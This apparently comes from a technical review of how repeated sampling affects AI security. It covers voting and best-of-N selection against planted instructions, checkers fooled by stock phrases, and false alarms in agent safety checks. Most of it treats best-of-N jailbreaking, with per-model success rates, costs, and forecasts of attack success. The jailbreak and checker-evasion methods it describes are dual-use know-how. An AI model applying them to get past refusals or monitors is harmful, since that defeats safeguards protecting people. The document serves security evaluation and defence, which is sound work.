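### Voting

Now suppose that a system draws five outputs for the same input, and that each calls for the attacker's action with probability p. The system might act if any of the five calls for it, if at least three do, or only if all five do. If the outputs are independent, the attacker's chances are:

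| Outputs needed for the system to act | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | 99% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 68% |
| All five | 0.03% | 7.8% |

With a single output, the attacker's chances would be 20% and 60%. Requiring all five outputs to agree helps the defender in both columns, while acting on any one of them helps the attacker in both. A majority vote helps the defender when p is 0.2 and the attacker when p is 0.6.

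*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that when there are only two possible answers, adding votes makes the answer with a probability above one half increasingly certain to win. In the paper's multiple-choice experiments, adding votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones, so overall accuracy could rise and then fall.

Attack success can instead fall and then rise as the number of votes grows. If half of a set of attacks have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0.6, the attacker succeeds on 40% of goals with one output and on 37% with a vote of five. With 101 votes the rate is about 49%, because the weaker attacks almost always lose and the stronger ones almost always win. A developer who tested only the vote of five would conclude that voting reduces attack success.

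Many voting systems pick the most common answer, so when there are more than two possible answers, the attacker may need less than half the votes. Suppose 30% of outputs call for the attacker's action and the other 70% are split evenly between four reasonable ways of doing the user's task. Each of those gets 17.5%, so given enough votes the attacker's action will usually win. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes the opposite case in mathematics, where wrong answers scatter over many values and the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Planted instructions that ask for one specific action can give the attacker this advantage instead.

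All of these figures assume that the outputs are independent. If all five outputs are identical, the any-success, majority and unanimity rules all give the attacker the same chance as a single output, which is 20% when p = 0.2. Similarly, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a group of models whose errors are perfectly correlated is no more accurate than one model.

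Partial copying weakens the strictest rule most. Suppose the five outputs are copies in half of all sessions and independent in the rest, and each succeeds with probability p = 0.2. Compared with full independence, the attacker's success rate falls from 67% to 44% when one success is enough, and rises from 5.8% to 13% when a majority must succeed. When all five must succeed, it rises from 0.03% to 10%, more than 300 times as high. Using different models may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

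### Agreement with a limit on retries

Exact agreement isn't practical for long answers, because two models almost never write the same text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead. Its algorithm draws an answer from one of several models, computes how likely each model was to write it, and tends to reject answers that only a few of the models would plausibly have produced. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

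The retry formula also applies here. If each round accepts an answer with probability Z, the algorithm returns nothing after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest models in the group, and the developer decides how many models to count as safe. Suppose that average is one in a million and Z = 0.05. With 10 rounds, the risk is at most one in 100,000, but the algorithm returns nothing 60% of the time. With 100 rounds, it returns nothing only 0.6% of the time, but the bound on the risk rises to one in 10,000.

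The guarantee helps against a fault hidden in a minority of the models. Kalai and colleagues expect it to help less against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Even the safest models in the group may all be unsafe against such a jailbreak.

### Selecting the highest score

In best-of-N sampling for reliability, a checker scores the candidates and the system acts on the top one. This helps the attacker if hostile candidates tend to outscore clean ones. Suppose 10% of candidates are hostile and the system draws 16. If hostile candidates always score higher, the attacker's chance of success is 81%. If the scores don't distinguish between the two, it stays at 10%, and if hostile candidates always score lower, it is practically zero.

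Large N can be dangerous even when the checker is usually right. Suppose that nine in ten hostile candidates score below every clean one and the rest score above every clean one. The attacker's chance of success falls from 10% with one candidate to 3.9% with four, then climbs to 15% with 16 and 63% with 100, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare outputs that fool the checker. Iyengar proves more generally that as N grows, the outcome depends only on how many of the very highest-scoring candidates are good.

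A checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to use for selecting one answer from many. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer that one strong scoring system rated highest gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, but only about 43% on a set of difficult science questions. Asking a single model to accept or reject each answer did better on the science questions, at 46% to 49%.

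An attacker can also try to influence the score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers for mathematical answers, reports that models used as checkers tend to accept too many answers. When the whole response was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, checkers accepted it 6% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model, and larger models weren't reliably safer. These were empty answers rather than hostile actions, but an attacker who can write text that the checker reads may be able to fool it in a similar way. Asking the checker several times may not help, because an answer that fools it once will often fool it again.

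### What strict rules cost honest users

Most pages aren't hostile, unlike those in the examples, and on ordinary pages strict rules make a system complete fewer tasks. Suppose that each output on an ordinary task has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A system that acts only when all five outputs are right will complete 77% of tasks, compared with 95% for a single output and 99.9% for a majority vote of five. It also has to generate five outputs for each task.

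Ending the session at every block has a similar drawback, because safety checks sometimes block harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on the company's own traffic. At that rate, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occur independently. Stopping each time would make long tasks impractical, so Anthropic lets the agent continue, and a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

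A check can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when it gets only one attempt at each. Iyengar examined an agent that fixes software bugs, with a model scoring each proposed fix. With one attempt per bug, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct. The best plan was no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

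That plan is sensible when the only risk is a bad fix. Retries make a strict check tolerable for honest users, but they also give an attacker more chances to pass it. If false alarms were rare enough, the developer could stop at a block instead of allowing a retry, which would avoid much of this conflict. But a check can also lower its false-alarm rate by letting more dangerous actions through. Claude Code's quick first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

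## Best-of-N jailbreaking and other sampling experiments

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested how often an attacker succeeds by making the same harmful request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes each time. The attack needs only ordinary access to the model. It doesn't use the results of earlier attempts, so the attempts are close to the independent draws that the formulas for ASR@N assume.

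### How the attack works

In best-of-N jailbreaking, a program takes a request that the model normally refuses, changes it at random while keeping it readable to a person, and sends it to the model. GPT-4o then judges whether the response is harmful. If it isn't, the program makes a fresh set of random changes to the original request and tries again. It stops at the first harmful response or when it reaches the limit on attempts.

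For text, the program changes the request's spelling and capitalisation. For models that accept images, it writes the request in a picture, with random fonts, colours, sizes and positions. For models that accept speech, it alters a recording of the request, for example by changing the speed, pitch or background noise.

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They sampled at temperature 1 and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images or audio.

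At that scale, even a rare judging error would produce many false successes, so the program ignored very short responses and those that mostly repeated the request. The researchers read every response the judge still flagged and counted it as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

The human review probably made some of the rates too low. The program stopped at the first response the judge flagged, so if a reviewer then rejected that response, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. This may explain why the paper reports 94% success on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while Schaeffer and colleagues treat the attack as successful on every goal.

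### Success rates and costs

| Model | Text, 100 attempts | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 95% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 92% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 50% | 25% | 59% |

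When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them, or one in 159. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that both models were very safe.

On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts had already succeeded within 100. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% had. The researchers had turned off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, because an attacker would do the same.

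A run with 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the judge that checked the answers. Extending it to 10,000 attempts cost $866 and raised the success rate by another 39 percentage points. A run of 10,000 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3,428. With the cheapest models, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

The attack also worked on models with extra defences. It succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to write something harmful. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with other defences, but the rate rose to 67% after the researchers changed the general instructions they gave the model.

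Requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on the others. When the researchers ranked the requests by the number of attempts they took, the correlation between two models' rankings was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The number of attempts for any one request often varied by factors of ten or a hundred. Some of this variation is luck, because even with a fixed per-attempt probability, the first success comes within a tenth of the expected number of attempts about one time in ten.

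All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The experiment still helps explain why repetition works, because the researchers also varied each part of the attack separately.

### Plain repetition and varied prompts

To find out how much the random changes contributed, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times in its original wording. With random changes, at least one of 500 attempts succeeded for 66% of requests on GPT-4o, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those rates were 3.5 to 22 times the rates for plain repetition, which must have been between about 3% and 19%. With images, plain repetition never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

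Plain repetition works better on some small open models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests, without changing the wording. No request worked in a single attempt. With 100 attempts, half worked, according to the stricter of two judges.

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) reports that sampling the same prompt repeatedly on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 46% with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000. How much changing the prompt helps therefore depends a good deal on the model.

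### Temperature

Hughes and colleagues found that repeating an unchanged text request at temperature 0 brought almost no benefit, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This would be expected if the answers were nearly identical.

Random changes to the request still worked at temperature 0. After 10,000 text attempts, the success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each new wording gives the model a different input, so its most likely answer can change even when the decoder adds no randomness. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore gives limited protection against someone who can reword the request, but it may help more when a retry loop keeps sending the same planted text.

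Commercial models also give varying answers at temperature 0, like the open model in the Thinking Machines test. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Haiku and 58.5% for Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues saw similar variation, but think it contributed little to their success rates compared with the changes in wording.

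Raising the temperature increases an attacker's success only up to a point. Beyer and colleagues repeatedly sampled Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt and found that success peaked near temperature 1, then fell sharply because the model's answers stopped making sense.

### Prompts that work only some of the time

Hughes and colleagues then resent prompts that had worked, 100 times each, at temperature 1. On average, the model gave a harmful response again 30% of the time with text, 25% with images and 15% with audio. Among the text models, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, prompts tended to work either every time or never.

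These rates are low for anyone who wants a dependable prompt, but much higher than they would be if all versions of a request worked equally well. For half of the requests, all 250 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. If every version of such a request had the same chance of working, that chance would probably be below 1%, and a version that had worked once would almost always fail the next time. The results suggest that most versions almost never work and a few work fairly often, as in the earlier example where 2% of versions worked half the time.

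Biroli measured this spread directly on five small open models, mostly by drawing 100 variations of each request and 300 responses to each variation. The variations came mainly from random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted distribution for a typical request has many variations with almost no chance of success and a few with a high chance, while on Gemma 2 9B the variations differ much less.

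The spread affects how an attacker should divide the attempts. Hughes and colleagues found no gain in efficiency from drawing several responses to each variation, but Biroli finds that doing so can sometimes save computing power.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for patterns in the successful prompts, but found no clear link between the kind of change and the subject of the request. They found no difference when they used models to compare successful prompts with failed ones. They conclude that the attack works because random changes add variety to the input, and that the particular changes matter much less.

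The comparison with plain repetition supports the first part of this conclusion. The second part is less certain, because the repeat rates show that some versions of a request work far better than others, and failing to find a pattern doesn't rule one out. Whether a pattern exists makes little difference to the attacker, who can try many versions until one works. A developer who blocks one kind of change will probably gain little, since other kinds may work as well.

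On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combining the random changes with a second jailbreak method cut the number of attempts needed to reach the same success rate from 6,000 to 218. The second method alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests.

### Better prompts or more responses

Many jailbreak methods improve one prompt over many steps and then draw a single response to it. Beyer and colleagues examined how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computing power between improving the prompt and drawing responses. They ran five existing methods against four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompt from every step, and drew many responses to each prompt.

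One step of improvement took between 35 and 392 times as much computing power as drawing a response, depending on the method. With the same total computing power, drawing more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker could match the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computing power.

The number of responses also changed which models looked safest. These are the success rates after 250 steps of one method:

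| Model | One response | At least one of 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response but less safe with 50. The bottom two models in the table are nearly equal in the first column but differ by 41 points in the second.

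Part of the reason is that improving the prompt mainly made refusals rarer, without making the remaining answers more harmful. Only one method, and to a lesser extent a second, produced prompts that consistently improved over time. Some of the success that researchers attribute to prompt improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts these methods make.

Beyer and colleagues got similar results whether they drew all the responses from the final prompt or spread them over earlier ones, but Hughes and colleagues gained a great deal from fresh variations. Successive prompts from one optimization run may be too similar to offer the same benefit. Beyer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best way to divide responses among prompts could be quite different for a large commercial model.

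### How judges affect the results

In the experiment with 100 unchanged requests to Llama 2, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 50% with one judge and 100% with another. The second judge was a keyword check that accepts any response without a standard refusal phrase. Some of the model's responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The same group found an even larger gap for an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. The attack succeeded in 96% of cases according to the keyword check and 2.7% according to the stricter judge. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses were just translations of the request back into English.

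Nguyen and colleagues also compared two attacks under different limits. One led the other by 32 percentage points at first, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of responses and how one attack organised its search. They made both changes together, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

Language models used as judges can also change their verdicts from one run to the next. Monteuuis and colleagues noticed that prompts from published attacks often failed when reused, so they proposed a stricter measure that counts a prompt as successful only if all k evaluations find a harmful response. They applied it to four attacks, including best-of-N jailbreaking, on five open models.

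Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. But the drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge scoring borderline responses inconsistently. It doesn't show how often the prompts fail on the target model. The repeat rates from Hughes and colleagues are better evidence of that.

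With ten evaluations, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move the result by 10 percentage points.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the stricter rule during the search, accepting a prompt only after it passed ten evaluations. This raised the later success rate under the ten-evaluation measure by 12 to 30 percentage points. An attacker can therefore select for reliable prompts, though the search takes longer.

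### At least once or every time

ASR@N and the stricter measure are valid for different threats. A prompt with p = 0.3, the average repeat rate for text prompts in the best-of-N experiment, has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries and a 0.0006% chance of working every time.

Across a set of goals, more tries raise ASR@N towards the share of goals on which the attack can succeed at all, and lower the stricter measure towards the share on which it never fails.

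The first number matters to an attacker who needs one answer and can try freely. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer, which may be difficult for an amateur who can't check technical instructions.

The second number matters when an attack needs several successes and ends at the first failure. Suppose a project needs ten harmful answers and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3. If the provider closes the account after one refusal, the attacker will almost certainly fail. If refusals have no consequences, the attack is practical because the attacker can repeat each question until the model answers, which takes about 33 attempts on average for all ten answers.

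Other attackers get only one chance, such as someone who plants text on a page that an agent will read once. For them, the per-attempt probability is the right measure, and the other two measures can mislead. Someone who sells or publishes a jailbreak also needs it to work reliably, because the people who use it may not be willing to try it 100 times.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2025) reports that the attack is similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In a forum discussion of the paper, the researchers reported a success rate of 69.2% on the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

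The studies of later models use different attacks and fewer attempts, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rose from 12% with a single query to 44% with repeated queries. Three other attacks started below 4% and gained less than two percentage points each. Repeating an attack helps little when each attempt has almost no chance of success on nearly all the goals.

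*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models. One family of attacks worked on GPT-5.4 in only 1.7% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded for three of the five requests. The same attacks never worked on GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The paper calls this resistance absolute, but five requests and a limited number of attempts are not enough to support that conclusion.

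In the largest of these tests, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) disguised each of 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed ways, for 46,956 attempts per model. Only 80 attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). A response needed votes from at least four of five judge models to count as a success.

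As before, such averages don't determine ASR@N. If every request had the same chance of success as the average on Fable 5, 10,000 independent attempts per request would succeed at least once on about 97% of requests. But if the 17 successes came from a few unusually easy requests, further attempts might raise ASR@N very little.

Adaptive attacks did much better in the same study. A search that rewrote its prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. The rate was 8.8% on the newer Fable 5.1, although Franco used a different model to write the attacks in that test. Most successes came within one or two rounds of rewriting and further rounds added little, so the attacker gained mainly by raising the probability of success per attempt.

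Attackers can also adapt during a conversation, because they see each reply before writing the next message. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models rank differently when testers hold a conversation than when they send a single message.

Jailbreaking some of the newest models has become expensive. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single area (chemical, biological or cyber attacks). The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. They did find them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models.

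The $9 run on GPT-4o in 2024 isn't a fair comparison with a search for a universal jailbreak. The run used a separate prompt for each request, and many of those prompts would have failed on the next try. A universal jailbreak has to work across many requests, so it would probably cost more to find even on an equally vulnerable model. The hundredfold range in FAR.AI's test is stronger evidence that safeguards make a difference, because the testers attacked all four models under the same conditions.

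## Does attack success follow a power law?

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so evaluators would like to make 100 or 1,000 and predict the rest. To do that, they need to know how the failure rate falls as attempts increase. Some researchers have found that it follows a power law in jailbreaking data, while others argue that it eventually falls faster. When the forecast extends to ten times as many attempts, the choice of curve usually changes the answer by a few percentage points. At 100 or 1,000 times as many, it can change the predicted failure rate by a large factor.

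### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues plotted −log(ASR@N) against N on logarithmic axes and got nearly straight lines for many of the models they attacked. The lines had similar slopes but very different heights. Extra attempts therefore helped the attacker at a similar rate on these models, which differed mainly in how easily the first attempts broke them.

The researchers then fitted a line to the results from 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecast success rates differed from the measured rates by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio).

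The forecasts were accurate for models with a low final success rate, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with a high one. When the success rate is high, a small error in forecasting it can mean a large relative error in the failure rate. If the true success rate is 95% and the forecast is 90%, the forecast failure rate is 10%, twice the true rate of 5%.

GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downward, so failures fell faster than a power law predicts. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the curve flattened at large N, as would happen if some requests never succeeded however many times they were tried. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to judge verdicts that they overturned on human review.

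They also suggest that the attack may eventually work on any request, although they call for tests at much larger N. The fit is not evidence for this suggestion, because the formula makes ASR@N approach 100% as N grows, whatever the fitted constants are.

### Forecasts from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues used a tenth as many attempts and a Beta distribution to describe how the probability that an attempt succeeds varies between requests. They tested three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two judges, in 12 set-ups. The attacks were the random rewording that Hughes and colleagues used; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to append to the request; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests.

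In each set-up, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests to measure the true curve. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and used only those to predict ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The baseline puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for one goal. If a request fails in all 100 attempts, the baseline sets its per-attempt success probability to zero and predicts that it will never succeed. The Beta fit uses the results from all requests to estimate how many of those with no successes so far will succeed later.

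The version that worked best needs only the failure rate after n attempts and the fitted exponent a:

failure rate at N ≈ failure rate at n × (n/N)^a

Suppose an attack still fails on 25% of requests after 100 attempts and a = 0.37, which is close to the result for random rewording on GPT-4.1 mini. The forecast failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%.

These are the results with one of the two judges, a classifier published with the HarmBench requests:

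| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Beta forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random rewording | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.97% | 99.71% | 97.5% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random rewording | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

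The average error of 1.66 points slightly overstates accuracy, because in five of the 12 set-ups the measured rate was above 98%, which leaves little room for error. In the six set-ups where it was below 95%, the average error was 2.5 points, still far below the baseline's 17.3.

The errors also look larger when expressed as failure rates. For Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1 mini, the forecast success rate was only 0.26 percentage points too low, but the forecast failure rate was 0.29% when the measured rate was 0.03%. Feng and colleagues report that their forecasts, like those of Hughes and colleagues, tend to underestimate the attacker's success.

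The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 set-ups. This is fairly weak support, since a set of 159 requests contains few of the very hard ones that determine the curve at large N. The paper's confidence intervals cover uncertainty in a, but not the possibility that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape. The method is available as a Python package called SABER, according to Microsoft's page on Feng and colleagues' work.

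### Attacks can change places

A forecast matters most when a ranking based on one attempt would be misleading. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate in a single attempt, but random rewording overtook it at 15 attempts and led by 17 percentage points after 1,000.

This is because ADV-LLM worked often on some requests and almost never on many others. In the fitted distributions, its average success probability per attempt was about 27%, compared with 15% for random rewording, but its exponent was only 0.16, compared with 0.37. Once N is large, halving its failure rate takes about 76 times as many attempts, compared with 6.5 times for random rewording.

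Attempts differ in how much computing power they use, so one attack could easily need fewer attempts than another but more computing power. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computing power used, and fits a curve in which success rises quickly and then levels off.

### When even the safest request can be broken

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that when they sent harmful requests unchanged, the attacker's failure rate fell as a power law with the number of attempts. When they added text designed to get past the model's safety training, it fell much faster, and eventually exponentially. They call the added text a prompt injection, but here the user adds it to their own request, so it is a jailbreak.

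In their model, everything depends on the request that the attacker finds hardest. A power law needs requests with per-attempt probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that the added text raises every request to a probability of at least m. Each attempt then cuts the chance of survival by at least a factor of 1 − m, even for the safest request, and the failure rate becomes

(power law in N) × (1 − m)^N

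The second factor hardly matters until N approaches 1/m, and then it takes over. The table adds a minimum of m = 0.001 to the earlier example of a Beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 4:

| Attempts | Failure rate without a minimum | Failure rate with a minimum of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.0002% |

After 100 attempts the two cases would be very hard to tell apart, but after 10,000 one attacker would have failed on 4% of requests and the other on almost none.

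Halder and colleagues use a simplified model from physics to explain where such a minimum could come from. Each request creates a landscape of valleys, which are groups of similar answers, and the model is more likely to produce answers from a valley with more weight. Some valleys are unsafe, and the added text tilts the landscape towards them. With a slight tilt, the unsafe valleys still have almost no weight for some requests, which gives a power law. With a strong tilt, they have some weight for every request, which gives an exponential. This is one way the change could happen, but the simplified model has only two possible tokens, so it is weak evidence about how a real language model works internally.

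The change also depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, results for the small Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from a power law, while those for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo 4.5, roughly followed one.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli disputes both the power law and the usual explanation of the exponential. In Biroli's model, the per-attempt success probability is log-normally distributed across requests, so its logarithm follows a bell curve.

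In the curve fitted to Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models tested, half of the requests have a chance of success per attempt below about 1.2%, about 10% are below 0.12%, and about 0.4% are below 0.012%. The first tenfold drop in probability cuts the share of requests by a factor of about five, and the next by more than 20. Under a power law, both factors would be the same.

Hard requests therefore become scarce faster than a power law allows, and the exponent rises as N grows. Biroli measured the local exponent, which is the slope of the failure curve at a given N, on Qwen2.5 7B with two judges:

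| Attempts | Exponent, Granite judge | Exponent, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A rising exponent alone doesn't rule out a Beta distribution, because a Beta distribution's exponent also rises at small N before settling at a. But here the exponent rose by between 0.11 and 0.16 with each roughly threefold increase in attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

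To compare forecasts, Biroli fitted each curve to data from up to 100 variations of each request and predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000. The errors below are in powers of ten, so 0.30 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of two:

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
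| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

With the Granite judge, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. The log-normal also did better with the HarmBench judge. When Biroli fitted the log-normal to half of the requests and predicted the other half, it was usually more accurate than the Beta distribution.

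These results are consistent with the small errors Feng and colleagues found, because Feng and colleagues forecast over a tenfold range and measured errors in percentage points, while Biroli forecast over a hundredfold range and measured errors in the failure rate. A rising exponent would also produce underestimates like those Feng and colleagues report. The underestimates in the original forecasts may have another cause, since the formula Hughes and colleagues fitted matches the Beta result only when ASR@N is close to 100%.

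Biroli tested a narrow set of systems. All five models were open and had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and only two of the three Qwen models had runs of 10,000 variations. The main attack added random noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a commercial system. A smaller test that changed letters instead showed the same general pattern.

Biroli's forecast used 30,000 responses per request to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. The comparison is therefore a good test of the curve's shape, but it doesn't show that an evaluator could recover that shape from 100 responses.

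### The hardest request in the test

Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the hardest request in a finite test set. Once the attacker has probably succeeded on all the others, the failure rate depends almost entirely on that request.

The data from Qwen2.5 3B with the Granite judge followed the log-normal curve for roughly the first 100 attempts. The local exponent then rose sharply from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the 400 requests, larger subsets followed the curve for longer before diverging from it.

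Halder and colleagues may still be right about their own attacks. Biroli didn't reanalyse their data, and the log-normal model doesn't cover attacks that search step by step for effective text. Both explanations require a minimum per-attempt probability, but Halder and colleagues attribute it to the attack, while Biroli attributes it to the choice of requests. A larger test set could help show which explanation is right. If the exponential regime starts later when the researchers add more requests, the test set was too small. If it starts at the same point, the attack has probably raised the minimum for all requests.

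If an evaluator cares only about a fixed list of requests, the exponential is real whatever its cause. It becomes unreliable when the evaluator uses it to predict results for other requests.

### How judge errors bend the curve

Judge error is a third possible source of a minimum. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, every request appears to have a per-attempt success probability of at least f. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, if these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. An f of 0.1% would therefore produce an apparent exponential much like the one in the table above, even if some requests were unbreakable.

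Biroli checked the judges by labelling 500 responses by hand, without seeing their verdicts. After excluding 37 unclear cases and adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Biroli estimated that 14% of the responses flagged by the Granite judge were harmful. The figure was 79% for the HarmBench judge and 88% for responses that both judges flagged.

Granite did worst on the 20 hardest requests, where accuracy mattered most. Only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Its false alarms made up about 1.4% of all responses to these requests. At that rate, a judge would have a 76% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts, even if every attempt had failed.

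This changes how to interpret the exponential regime that Biroli found on Qwen2.5 3B. The hardest request appeared to succeed in 0.9% of attempts, but nearly all of those successes were probably the judge's mistakes. With the HarmBench judge, no such regime appeared within 10,000 attempts, and it would start at about 20,000 according to the fitted curve.

When N is large, a judge's false alarms can inflate the measured success rate even if most of its flags are correct. The HarmBench judge flagged about 0.28% of all responses, and about 79% of those flags were correct, so about 0.06% of all responses were false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the requests, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 45% of the requests where the attack never worked, and 10,000 attempts would do so on over 99%.

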